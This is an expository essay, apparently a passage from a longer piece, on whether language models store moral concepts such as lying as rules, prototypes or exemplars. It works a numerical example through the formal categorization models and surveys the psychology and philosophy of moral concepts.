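# Whether language models represent moral concepts as rules, prototypes, or exemplars

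## Three ways to store a moral concept

A moral concept is what a person or machine uses to sort acts into categories such as lying, cruelty or theft. Large language models use moral concepts when they label one message manipulative and another merely blunt, or refuse a request because the result would deceive somebody. Developers give some models written principles during training, but they don't program in a test for dishonesty. The model learns the concept from text and feedback, and what form the concept then takes is an open question. Psychologists who study human concepts have three main proposals, each of which is also a hypothesis about language models. The model may apply a rule, compare the act with a prototype (a summary of the typical case), or compare it with exemplars (particular cases from its training).

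Lying is a good test case for these three accounts because it has a familiar definition but also includes cases that seem atypical. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave his readers a list of ten lies and asked which were permissible. Whereof One Can Speak's *Lies and Damn Lies, But No Statistics* (2015) reproduces the list, which begins with a man who lies to his wife about where they are going so that he can get her to a surprise birthday party. He has lied by the traditional philosophical definition, which is saying what you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. Yet many people would hesitate to call him dishonest. In the three experiments of *Are liars ethical* (2014), participants judged people who told lies meant to benefit others to be more moral than people who told the truth, though in the first experiment telling the truth was also selfish. An account of the concept therefore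 has to explain both how people judge whether the man lied and how they judge whether he did anything wrong.

### Rules, prototypes and exemplars

A rule is a condition, possibly with listed exceptions, that settles whether a case falls under a concept. Philosophers call the strictest version the classical theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) illustrates it with the concept of a bachelor: someone is a bachelor if and only if he is an unmarried man. To categorize a case, a thinker checks it against each part of the definition. The husband meets every condition for lying, so he has lied as fully as a perjurer has. If the concept is *wrongful* lying, the rule needs a further clause to excuse him, and some traditions have written such clauses. All Daf's *Lying as a Joke or to Conceal a Surprise*, a guide to Jewish law, does not forbid lying to conceal a surprise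 party, though it advises planners to try to avoid an outright lie and prefers wording that is true on one reading. Under a rule like this, the verdict depends on whether the clause covers the husband, not on how much his remark resembles other lies.

A prototype is a summary of a category, such as the average of its members. A person or model assigns a new item to the category whose prototype is closest. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes a prototype as having the same structure as a member of the category, with features that are frequent, average or otherwise representative. In 1981, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed a prototype for the word "lie" in which the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. A statement with only one or two of these features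 can still count as a lie to some degree. The husband's remark has all three, so by their prototype it is a clear lie. But a summary of the lies that people actually complain about would probably also include that the liar gains something, the victim loses something, and the liar hopes nobody ever finds out. None of these fits the husband, who will reveal the truth himself within the hour. By this fuller summary his remark is a marginal case, and it would be natural to judge it a lie only to some degree. The prototype hypothesis therefore predicts little about a case until someone states which features the summary contains.

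An exemplar is a particular stored case with which a person or model compares new cases. (In this literature the word does not mean a morally admirable person.) On the exemplar hypothesis, the judge needs no summary but compares the new case with earlier ones, such as the colleague who faked an illness or the cousins who told their aunt they were taking her to the dentist, and gives more weight to the labels of closer cases. The husband's lie resembles those told for other surprise parties, which nobody held against the organizers. It also resembles the lies of many husbands who deceived their wives about where they were going, so the outcome depends on which similarities count most. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, describe the contrast in terms of distance. A prototype requires one measurement, from the new case to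 the summary, while exemplars require many, from the new case to each stored one. Zhang and colleagues point out that abstraction saves memory but may discard information. An average over all lies would lose the small cluster of harmless ones that includes the party lie, while a store of exemplars would keep it.

The difference matters most in cases without close precedent. Suppose a man has a chatbot send his mother an affectionate message every morning in his name. If a model applies a rule, its verdict should depend on whether he intends her to believe something false. If it uses a prototype, the verdict should depend on how closely the arrangement resembles an ordinary lie overall. If it uses exemplars, the verdict would depend largely on whether the most similar stored cases are ghostwritten letters or impersonation scams. The difference also matters for value editing, which is any deliberate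 change to a trained model's moral judgments or dispositions. Rewriting a rule would affect every case the rule covers. Moving a prototype would shift verdicts by degrees across the category, and adding exemplars would mostly affect verdicts on similar cases. A developer who wants a model to tolerate surprise parties but no other deception would benefit from knowing which account is closest to the truth.

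### Theories and hybrids

The theory view, one of two other proposals, holds that a concept is a small explanation of why things belong together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an animal that is born a skunk and comes to look and behave like a cat. Children reliably answer that it is still a skunk, because they presume that something deeper than appearance makes a skunk what it is. *The definition of lie* (Sweetser, 2012) similarly traces the meaning of "lie" to shared cultural models of how people exchange information. Such a model might explain why the party is an exception, which a rule would only list. People rely on one another for true information because they need it, and a lie abuses that reliance. The wife doesn't need the truth for the next hour and would, if asked later, be glad she had not had it.

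The simplest hybrid of these structures is a rule with remembered exceptions, such as "lying is wrong, except in these few cases." In experiments by Emma Levine, which Chicago Booth describes, many participants accepted lies to people who were emotionally fragile, near death or likely to be confused by the truth, and also lies that helped someone save face in public. They could have memorized these exceptions, but approval in her vignettes also rose as the truth seemed less valuable and more harmful, so a single principle that honesty matters when the truth is useful would produce the same list. Another kind of hybrid stores several summaries per category. Bennett and Gobet describe SUSTAIN, a computer model of human learning that represents a category by a few clusters and creates a new one only after a surprise, such as a failed prediction. Such a learner might have one cluster for self-serving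 lies and another for lies about parties and presents. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers now accept a mixed account, in which people use prototypes, exemplars and theories on different occasions, even for the same subject matter.

### Typicality and severity

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns typicality, or how good an example of a category people judge something to be. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch made the idea famous in the 1970s. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they categorize atypical members more slowly and less accurately. The ordering from best to worst examples is called a typicality gradient. Prototypes explain the gradient directly, because a robin is closer to the average bird. Exemplars also explain it, because a robin resembles many of the birds a person has seen. A rule alone explains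 it less easily, because a penguin meets the definition of a bird as fully as a robin does.

Immoral acts also seem to vary in how typical they are. In *A Cognitive-Representational Account of Intuitive Moral Judgment*, Fransson and Ask (2010) asked 27 psychology students to read short sentences and press one key for "immoral" and another for "irreproachable", as fast as they could without mistakes. The sentences included a common and a rare violation of each of eight moral norms. For fairness, the common violation was an employer paying men more than women, and the rare one was a judge giving men lighter sentences. The students took an average of 282 milliseconds per syllable to judge the common violations and 317 to judge the rare ones, a difference that Fransson and Ask liken to the one between robins and ostriches. The sample was small, and Fransson and Ask measured typicality by how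 often the students had heard of or encountered such an event. Frequency is only a rough proxy for typicality, since people often see chickens but don't think of them as typical birds.

Severity, or how wrong people judge an act to be, is distinct from typicality. The two are easy to confuse because "a clear case of cruelty" can mean a textbook example or an appalling one. The Gothenburg experiment included two sentences that differed in typicality but not clearly in severity. One described a stepfather battering his stepson, and the other described a nurse battering a disabled person. The students rated the first as the more frequent kind of event, but their ratings of wrongfulness did not reliably differ.

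Conversely, an act can be a clear example of its category but only moderately wrong. In *An Empirically-Derived Taxonomy of Moral Concepts*, Landy and Bartels (2018) needed acts that each violated exactly one of the foundations in Moral Foundations Theory, which are categories of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty). Their fairness violations included edging ahead of someone in a long line, and their authority violations included sending out an email that calls the boss an idiot. Few people would dispute these labels, yet the average wrongness of the acts under each foundation was between 5.20 and 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 9.

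Landy and Bartels matched the foundations for severity because they worried that participants might otherwise group the acts by how bad they were and ignore what kind of wrong they involved. Reaction times give this worry some support. The Gothenburg students also answered more quickly when events were more wrongful, and once Fransson and Ask controlled for this, the remaining link between typicality and speed was weak, with an average partial correlation of about 0.07. Studying a language model by asking it how bad various lies are has the same problem. The answers measure severity, so an ordering of lies from trivial to terrible is not evidence of a prototype.

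### What there is to look at in a language model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the weights on an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts well. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it already has a good deal of information about lying, since the next line of a novel or an advice column often depends on who has deceived whom. Post-training then trains the base model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by rewarding responses that people or other models rate highly. Either stage could shape a moral concept, but neither keeps a file of past cases. For a language model, the exemplar hypothesis therefore means that the weights preserve enough about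 individual training cases for those most similar to a new case to influence the model's verdict on it.

The text passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each transforming the previous layer's output. An activation is the list of numbers, possibly thousands, that the model computes at one layer while processing a text. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a line in this space along which some property of the text varies. If passages about honest people tend to fall towards one end of a line and passages about liars towards the other, that line may be an honesty direction.

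Researchers have a few standard tools for finding such structure. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property off a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It splits activations into many components, called features, each of which tends to respond to a single topic or idea. Researchers then work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain certain information, but the model may not use it. Steering comes closer to testing use, because it shows whether changing the activations changes the model's judgments.

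### Three meanings of "represent"

The claim "the model represents lying as a rule" has at least three possible meanings. It may be about the pattern of the model's judgments. If the verdict flips whenever the speaker's belief changes, and stays the same whatever else changes, then the judgments are rule-like regardless of what produces them. The claim may also be about what the activations encode, for example whether they represent the speaker's belief separately from the harm done. Or it may be about the procedure the model writes out when it reasons in text before answering, as many current models do.

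None of these guarantees the others. A regularity in behaviour need not correspond to any stored item. In Daniel Dennett's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can make sense to describe a chess computer as thinking that it is good to get the queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, makes a related distinction between how people represent a category and how they assign things to it. A person's category of balls includes golf balls and basketballs and comes with features such as "round". How that person decides that a bocce ball belongs is a separate matter, and Landy argues that either quick intuition or slow reasoning could go with the same stored category.

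A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because the text becomes part of the input for everything the model generates after it, but it need not be a full account of the computation. In the husband's case, a model might write out the definition of lying, check each condition and conclude that he lied. Its activations for the story might still be closer to those for stories about birthday presents than to those for stories about fraud. Over a hundred variations on the party, its verdicts might follow the definition in most cases but be more lenient whenever the surprise is a pleasant one. Such a model would be rule-like in what it writes, similarity-based in its activations and somewhere in between in its judgments.

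## What each hypothesis predicts, and why they are hard to tell apart

Psychologists have written each of the three hypotheses as a formula that takes a description of a case and returns a category or a probability. Anyone can fit each verbal version to whatever verdict people have already reached on a case, such as a lie told to keep a surprise party secret, but a formula also predicts the verdict on the next case. All three formulas treat a case as a point in a space whose dimensions are features, such as how much an act deceives someone and how much harm it does.

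### The formal models

The best-known rule model is RULEX ("rule plus exception"), which Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) proposed in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*. A learner tries out simple rules on one feature at a time, keeps one that works well enough, and memorizes the occasional exception. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, extended the model to features that vary by degree. A rule is then a cut-off on one feature, which forms a straight boundary at right angles to that feature's axis in the space of cases. The extended model also contains a small exemplar model, because it stores each exception as a case and applies it to near neighbours. Someone who has learned that an object 5 mm in size, with its line at 46 degrees, is an exception will probably treat one of 5.1 mm and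 46.3 degrees the same way. The probability that the exceptions override the rule is S / (S + v), where S is the new case's total similarity to the stored exceptions and v is a constant that lowers this probability as it grows.

The prototype model averages each category feature by feature and picks the one whose average is nearer to the new case.

For exemplars, the standard is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986. It measures the distance from the new case to every stored case and converts each distance into a similarity:

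similarity = exp(−c × distance)

An identical case has a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards zero as distance grows. The constant c sets how steep the fall is. The model then adds up the similarities within each category and takes the ratio:

probability of "wrong" = total similarity to wrong cases / total similarity to all cases

The full model can also give some features more weight than others, which represents attention, and can include a bias towards one answer.

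### A worked example

Suppose a judge has learned from six acts, each scored from 0 to 1 for deception and harm, in that order. Three were wrong: (0.9, 0.9), (0.8, 0.7) and (1.0, 0.8). Three were permissible: (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and the surprise-party lie at (0.9, 0.2). The rule "wrong if deception exceeds 0.5, unless harm is below 0.25" fits all six. Now suppose a husband tells his wife he is working late when he is out playing cards. His lie is as deceptive as the party lie but slightly more harmful, so it scores (0.9, 0.35).

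The rule classifies the card player's lie as wrong because deception is above 0.5 and harm is not below 0.25. For the prototype model, the wrong cases average (0.9, 0.8) and the permissible ones average (0.4, 0.17). The lie is 0.45 from the wrong average and √(0.50² + 0.18²), or about 0.53, from the permissible average. Because the wrong average is nearer, the prototype model also classifies the lie as wrong.

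The exemplar model needs six distances. With c = 5 they give these similarities:

| Stored case | Label | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | wrong | 0.550 | 0.064 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | wrong | 0.364 | 0.162 |
| (1.0, 0.8) | wrong | 0.461 | 0.100 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | permissible | 0.838 | 0.015 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | permissible | 0.716 | 0.028 |
| (0.9, 0.2), the party lie | permissible | 0.150 | 0.472 |

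The similarities to the wrong cases add up to 0.326 and those to the permissible cases to 0.515, so the probability of "wrong" is 0.326 / 0.841, or about 0.39. The exemplar model therefore makes "permissible" more likely, and the party lie supplies more than nine-tenths of the similarity on that side. This calculation uses straight-line distances, whereas Nosofsky and Palmeri add up the differences on each feature (city-block distance) because they think this suits features that people can easily attend to separately. Their measure puts the probability of "wrong" at 0.32, so "permissible" is still more likely.

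A second case separates the rule from the other two models. A letting agent describes a dark flat as "cosy", which is half deceptive and does slight harm, at (0.55, 0.26). Both numbers are just past the rule's cut-offs, so the rule classifies the description as wrong. The prototype model classifies it as permissible, because it is 0.18 from the permissible average and 0.64 from the wrong one. The exemplar model does too, because the similarities add up to 0.135 for wrong and 0.431 for permissible, which gives a probability of 0.24 for "wrong".

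The three models disagree in only a small part of the space. When deception is 0.9, the rule classifies an act as "wrong" once harm reaches 0.25, the prototype model at about 0.29, and the exemplar model at about 0.40. All three agree below 0.25 and above 0.40. When deception is 0.55, the thresholds are 0.25 for the rule, 0.45 for the exemplar model, and 0.56 for the prototype model, so the prototype model now requires more harm than the exemplar model. A test containing only obvious frauds and obvious kindnesses would not distinguish the three models.

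### Straight boundaries and linear probes

The prototype model always draws a straight boundary. Write w for the average of the wrong cases, p for the average of the permissible ones and x for a new case. The new case is nearer to w when

|x − w|² < |x − p|²

Expanding both sides produces the same term, |x|², on each. It cancels and leaves

2x · (w − p) > |w|² − |p|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers feature by feature and adding up the results. Everything except x is fixed, so the test is a weighted sum of the new case's features compared with a threshold. The boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two features. It passes through the midpoint between the averages, and its normal, the direction at right angles to it, is w − p. In the worked example w − p is (0.5, 0.63), and the test becomes

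0.5 × deception + 0.63 × harm > 0.63

The card player's lie scores 0.67 and passes. The agent's description scores 0.44 and doesn't.

A linear probe has this form. It multiplies each number in a model's activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Prototypes and a rule on one feature can both produce a straight boundary, so a probe could succeed with either. People often read a successful probe as a sign of prototypes because it could separate wrong acts from permissible ones if the language model's activations for each gathered around a different average. But the rule "wrong if deception exceeds 0.5" also uses a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on deception and 0 on harm. The normal to its boundary points along the deception axis, about 52 degrees away from the prototype model's. This difference is easy to see in a two-feature example, but the angle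 is hard to interpret in a model's activations because nobody knows beforehand which direction, if any, stands for deception.

A rule with an exception ought to be easier to detect, because its boundary has a corner. The worked rule permits acts at (0.45, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.2), but their midpoint, (0.725, 0.6), is wrong under the rule. No straight boundary can classify all three correctly, because if two points lie on one side of it, their midpoint does too. A researcher who chose cases this way could rule out a straight boundary in the space of deception and harm. This argument is weaker inside a network, where an earlier layer may already have applied the rule, including its exception, and a later layer may represent only the verdict, as a direction. A linear probe on the later layer would then succeed however complicated the rule was.

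A probe is also likely to find a straight boundary when there are few cases. In a space with d dimensions, a straight boundary can separate any d + 1 points in general position, however they are labeled. Activations often have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can fit a few hundred moral examples perfectly even with random labels. Only its accuracy on new examples is informative, and high accuracy shows that a straight boundary generalizes but not why.

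### Graded answers about odd numbers

Typicality gradients seem to offer more direct evidence, since a definition treats all members alike, but people also show these gradients for concepts that have definitions. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) tested odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure alongside categories that other psychologists had used, such as fruit and vehicle. In the first experiment, people rated how good an example each item was, and their ratings were graded for odd numbers as well as for fruit. In the second, people confirmed membership faster for the better examples of both kinds of category. The third experiment asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said that membership in odd number was not, but still gave graded ratings.

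Armstrong and her colleagues suggested that a concept has a core, which settles membership, and a separate procedure for quickly identifying likely members. This would reconcile the results, because the gradient would come from the identification procedure. A person might know exactly what makes a number odd and still find 7 a more obvious example than 447. Similarly, a language model that rates perjury a better example of a lie than the party deception might still apply one definition to both, so a gradient in its ratings is compatible with a rule.

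Asking whether something belongs to a category is more informative than asking how typical it is. *Natural categories* (1978) reports an experiment in which thirty students judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, in two separate sessions. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but on intermediate items such as bookends they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. This inconsistency is harder to explain with a sharp definition than typicality ratings are, but it is still possible, because RULEX allows for noise in how people perceive a case or where they place the cut-off. An act close to the cut-off will then fall on different sides on different occasions, so the average verdict will change gradually across the cut-off even though the learner applies a strict rule every time.

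A gradient is not evidence for prototypes over exemplars either. Hintzman's *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (1986) describes MINERVA 2, a simulated memory that stores a separate trace of every experience and no summaries. Given a category name, it activates all the traces according to their similarity to the cue and adds up their content. The result is a prototype that exists only at retrieval. Nosofsky and Johansen explain that exemplar models often classify an unseen prototype better than a training case because the prototype resembles many stored cases, whereas a particular training case may closely resemble only itself.

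### How one model can imitate another

Changing one constant, c, can reverse the exemplar model's verdict. With c = 5, it gave the card player's lie a 0.39 probability of being wrong. With c = 10, similarity falls so steeply that the party lie dominates, and the probability drops to 0.15. With c = 1, distant cases count nearly as much as close ones, the probability rises to 0.52, and the verdict matches the prototype model's. Changing the attention weights can also reverse the verdict. With c = 5 and no weight on harm, the probability would be about 0.68, and the model would behave much like a rule about deception. Researchers who estimate c and the attention weights from the same verdicts they want to explain therefore have considerable freedom to make the exemplar model fit.

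Rule models can also be adjusted to match the exemplar model's verdicts. Suppose a RULEX learner uses the rule "wrong if deception exceeds 0.5" and stores the party lie as an exception, rather than writing the exception as a clause about harm. The card player's lie has a similarity of 0.472 to that exception. With v = 0.3, the exception overrides the rule with a probability of 0.472 / 0.772, or 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for "wrong". This matches the exemplar model's answer to two decimal places, although the learner remembers only one case and a rule. Another learner might notice that "wrong if harm exceeds 0.5" fits all six acts without exceptions, and would find both the card player and the letting agent innocent, as the exemplar model does. A rule with enough exceptions can fit any set of verdicts. *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024),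 which compares models of human learning, gave its version of RULEX the exceptions as inputs and left the learning of exceptions for later work.

A summary can imitate exemplars if it contains more than an average. Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, argues that a summary that also stores correlations between features can produce the effects usually credited to exemplars, without storing any exemplars. In the worked example, storing the spread of each feature is enough. The wrong acts are tightly bunched, and the card player's lie is more than five standard deviations below their average harm. The permissible acts vary widely in deception because of the party lie, so the card player's lie is only 1.4 standard deviations from their average on that feature, and just under four on harm. A judge who modelled each category as a bell curve on each feature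 would therefore call the card player's lie permissible, whereas the simple prototype model calls it wrong. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, describe a similar problem with watermelons and basketballs. Watermelons vary more in size, so a sphere halfway between the two average sizes is more likely to be a watermelon, but this can't be worked out from the averages alone.

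Zubek and Kuncheva argue that prototype and exemplar models technically differ only in how many points represent a category. A prototype model uses one point and an exemplar model uses one for each example, so a model can also use some number in between. The varying abstraction model, which *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes, merges some exemplars and keeps others separate. SUSTAIN is also intermediate, with a few clusters per category. Zhang and colleagues describe the continuum in statistical terms. A prototype learner assumes a distribution of a fixed shape, such as a bell curve, and estimates its centre, while an exemplar learner builds the distribution from individual cases. Between them are mixtures, which represent a category as a weighted sum of several simple distributions.

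The choice of which cases to keep also changes what a model can do. Zubek and Kuncheva compare two old machine-learning methods for making this choice. Peter Hart's condensing method adds a case to memory whenever the cases already there would misclassify it, so it tends to keep exceptions and cases near the boundary. Wilson's editing method discards any case that its nearest neighbours would misclassify, on the assumption that it is probably noise. Condensing would normally keep the party lie. Editing with three neighbours would discard it, since the two acts closest to it are both wrong. Both methods store actual cases, but condensing resembles an exemplar theory and editing resembles a prototype theory.

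With so much overlap, accuracy is a poor way to tell the hypotheses apart. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived representations of everyday objects from language models and sorted the objects into categories using an exemplar strategy and a prototype strategy. The exemplar strategy was right about 87 per cent of the time on one collection of objects and 89 per cent on another, and the prototype strategy did slightly better. Both work because the categories are well separated. The result shows that the representations support categorization by similarity, but not which kind of similarity, if either, a language model uses.

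### What has separated the models in people

The best-known attempt to find a case where prototype and exemplar models make different predictions is a 1978 study by Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer. As MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, participants learned to sort geometric forms that varied in shape, size, colour and position, with two values for each. In one experiment, most members of category A had the value 1 on most features, so the prototype of A was 1111. The training item 1110 differs from the prototype on one feature and 1010 differs on two, so any prototype model must predict at least as much accuracy on 1110 as on 1010. But 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and from no member of B, while 1110 is one feature away from only one other member of A and from two members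 of B. Exemplar models therefore predict higher accuracy on 1010, which is what the experiment found.

Later researchers used this set of items in more than thirty experiments, and the results usually favored exemplar models. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued in 2000, as Zubek and Kuncheva report, that the categories are too small and ambiguous to represent natural ones. The categories are also very hard to learn. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 participants got through the nine training items without a mistake within 32 attempts. With so few items and so little structure, memorizing each item may be the only way to learn the categories.

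RULEX explains the average results on these items about as well as exemplars do, since a learner could use the first feature alone and remember two exceptions. But RULEX also predicted the pattern of answers that each person gave to new items reasonably well, and the exemplar model did not. Nosofsky and Palmeri found the same when they reanalysed data from 122 people who had learned to classify circles by size and by the angle of a line inside them. A hypothetical model that matched the group's average answers perfectly, and assumed that everybody behaved alike apart from random noise, explained only 46 per cent of the variation in how often each pattern of answers occurred. RULEX, with its constants fitted to the averages, explained 82 per cent. People had settled on different rules, and averaging their answers made the results look graded. Averaging a language model's verdicts over many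 prompts, or over several models, could hide different rules in the same way.

Which model fits best also depends on how much practice people have had. In a 1998 study, Smith and Minda found that a prototype model fitted people's answers better early in training and an exemplar model fitted them better later, as people came to know the individual items. People also differ after the same training. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, researchers trained 71 people to remember particular pairings of animals and scenes, and expected them to rely on those memories afterwards. A prototype model fitted 41 of them best and an exemplar model 14, while for 15 neither model did better than chance. The kind of category matters too. Bennett and Gobet point out that the exemplar model's lead on artificial categories with complex boundaries disappeared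 in a study of 10,000 natural images and more than 500,000 human decisions. Moral cases have far more features than coloured shapes, so results from the laboratory shapes are weak evidence about them.

Remembering a case is also different from using it to judge others. MacLellan and colleagues describe an experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth in which 108 people learned which club various fictional characters belonged to. They were more likely to recognize a character they had seen ten times than one they had seen once, but rated the two about the same when deciding on the club. Exemplar theory can explain this difference if, as *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* proposes, recognition depends on an item's total similarity to everything in memory, and classification depends on its similarity to one category relative to the others.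 Whichever theory is right, a language model's ability to recite a news story about a fraud does not show that it judges new frauds by comparing them with that story.

### Predictions

Two further changes to the worked example separate the hypotheses more clearly than accuracy or typicality does. The first adds an irrelevant detail. Every story gets a third score, 0.3 if it mentions a party and 0 if it doesn't. Of the six stored cases, only the party lie scores 0.3. With c = 5, the exemplar model gives the card player's lie a 0.59 probability of being wrong when the story has no party, but 0.29 when the card game takes place at one. The prototype model's verdict is "wrong" both times because averaging has diluted the detail, and the rule doesn't use it. A heavier weight on the detail would change the prototype model's verdict too.

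The second change is to test a case far from the stored ones, such as a cruel remark that is almost entirely true, at (0.2, 0.95). Every stored case is at least 0.65 away. The worked rule permits the remark because it involves little deception. The prototype model classifies it as wrong, and the exemplar model does the same with a probability of 0.66, though the remark's total similarity to all six cases is only about 0.13, compared with 0.84 for the card player's lie. A distant case can therefore show whether a judge applies a condition on deception, but it may not distinguish the prototype model from the exemplar model.

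The table lists the predictions of the plain version of each hypothesis and the main ways a more flexible version could still be true if those predictions failed.

| Observation | Rule with exceptions | Prototype | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality gradient | No degrees of membership, though ratings may still vary, as they do for odd numbers | Ratings fall with distance from the average | Ratings are highest for cases with many close neighbours in the category |
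| Effect of one odd training case | None beyond that case, or beyond its near neighbours if the learner stores it as an exception | A slight shift across the whole category, smaller when the category is large | A large effect on similar cases and little elsewhere |
| Effect of irrelevant surface similarity | None, unless a stored exception includes the detail | Little, unless the detail is common in one category | Strong when the detail matches a stored case, unless attention to it is low |
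| Sharpness at the border | An abrupt change, which noise can blur | A straight border, abrupt if the judge simply picks the nearer average and gradual if closeness sets a probability | A gradual change, along a border that can bend around single cases |
| Transfer to distant cases | The condition applies in full, however unfamiliar the case | The verdict depends on which average is nearer, even if both are far away | The verdict depends on the least distant stored cases, with low total similarity as a sign of unfamiliarity |

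## The same dispute about human moral concepts

The experiments that separated rules, prototypes and exemplars mostly used coloured shapes, circles and invented club members. Philosophers began a separate literature on moral concepts, and psychologists joined later. This literature matters for language models because they learn what "cruel" and "dishonest" mean from text that people wrote, and because researchers usually grade a model's moral verdicts against people's. If people apply moral concepts by resemblance, a model that applied a strict definition would disagree with some of the text it learned from.

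### Moral knowledge as trained recognition

In *Rules* (2015), the philosopher Paul Churchland argues that moral knowledge is a skill, like playing basketball or the piano. A novice who memorized 10,000 rules about dribbling and passing could not find the relevant one in time to use it. Brain processes run at no more than about a hundred cycles a second, yet people recognize an emotion in a face within a few tenths of a second, which is enough time for only a few dozen steps in sequence. Churchland says the brain can do this because trillions of connections work at the same time, and experience has gradually tuned their strengths.

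On this account, training produces a stock of prototypes. Churchland imagines a child who sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael. Within a second the child sees a theft, and the theft prototype leads the child to assume that the banana is Michael's, that he will be upset, and that somebody should step in. The child may be mistaken, since Michael might have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier. In that case the child needs a different prototype, and finding it can feel like a sudden realization.

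The paper's last section, *Moral conflict and moral reasoning*, applies the idea to abortion. One side cites the rule that innocent human persons have a right to go on living, and the other cites the rule that women have a right to control their own reproduction. These rules don't settle the matter because the two sides disagree about whether an early fetus is a person. One side likens it to a clutch of cells, or to an acorn that is not yet an oak. The other likens it to a defenceless person and asks how it differs from a newborn baby. Churchland takes no side, but describes both as trying to place the fetus closer to a prototype whose moral status nobody disputes.

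A defender of rules could describe the same argument differently. Both rules need a condition for being a person, and "personhood begins at conception" looks like a proposal for one. The abortion debate therefore shows people arguing about how to classify a case, which every account of concepts allows.

Churchland also points to chimpanzees, which punish theft without having language, and to an aunt who lost all use of language after a stroke but still divided pastries fairly among the children. These examples count against rules that people recite to themselves, but judgments can also follow a rule that nobody has put into words. The examples also don't apply to language models, which have plenty of language to store rules in. The point about speed applies better, since a model that answers at once has only a few dozen layers to work with, though it can get more steps by writing out its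 reasoning.

### The search for definitions

Stephen Stich reached a similar conclusion from the way philosophers argue. His 1993 essay *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, reprinted in 2012, begins with Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and paying your debts. Socrates replies with the case of a friend who left his weapons with you and has since lost his mind. Returning them would pay a debt without being just, so the definition fails. Rejecting a definition because of one counterexample makes most sense if people already know, without being able to state them, conditions that all just acts meet and no others do.

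For years, Stich had watched students look for such conditions. Most of them thought it acceptable to raise pigs for food but not human babies, and he asked them what the difference was. Intelligence can't be the difference, because an adult pig is more intelligent than a baby. The potential to be rational can't be the difference either, because some infants will never become more rational than a pig. When students answered that the difference was species, Stich asked them to suppose that Icelanders turned out to be a different species. Some students began to doubt their original verdict, and a few told him years later that they had been vegetarians ever since.

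Stich's explanation is that the students were looking for hidden conditions that do not exist. Research since the 1970s suggested that people classify fruit and birds by typical features or remembered instances, and moral concepts may work the same way. He adds that this might explain why moral teachers rely on parables and biography more than on definitions.

The argument depends on that "if", as Stich admits. He knew of no experiments on concepts such as justice or responsibility, though Coleman and Kay had published their study of "lie" in 1981. Typicality effects also don't rule out a definition, since people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has a definition. The students who became vegetarians are another problem for Stich. A person who judged only by resemblance could go on treating pigs and babies differently without naming a condition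 that separates them, but these students apparently thought they needed one.

A rule such as the commandment against murder settles a case only if "murder" has sharp conditions. The philosopher Mark Johnson argues in *Mind, Metaphor, Law* (2007) that moral and legal concepts instead have central and peripheral members, which lets them grow as circumstances change. His example of a changing concept is "planet", which had just stopped including Pluto. This is an odd choice, because astronomers excluded Pluto by voting for an explicit definition.

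In *How Moral Psychology Changes Moral Theory*, Johnson adds that people understand morality through metaphors, such as an account book in which kindness earns credit and a wrong creates a debt. Someone who thinks this way will infer that a victim may collect what is owed, which makes revenge seem reasonable. Someone who thinks of immorality as a disease will want to keep away from the wrongdoer. Johnson concludes that moral reasoning is mostly not deduction from principles, and that principles are summaries of what has worked before. But his evidence is largely the way people talk, and people may use an idiom such as "I owe you one" without it guiding their judgment.

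### Park's objection and the theory view

Park (2013), in *Prototypes, exemplars, and theoretical & applied ethics*, objects that philosophers had claimed a prototype or exemplar structure for moral concepts without experimental support, borrowing results from concepts like "chair" instead. Park treats Johnson separately because Johnson did argue from experiments, and accepts that moral concepts may turn out to have both structures. Park's *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts* gives a reason for caution about such borrowing. When James Hampton tested eight abstract concepts in 1981, "crime" and "science" showed prototype structure, but "belief" and "instinct" did not.

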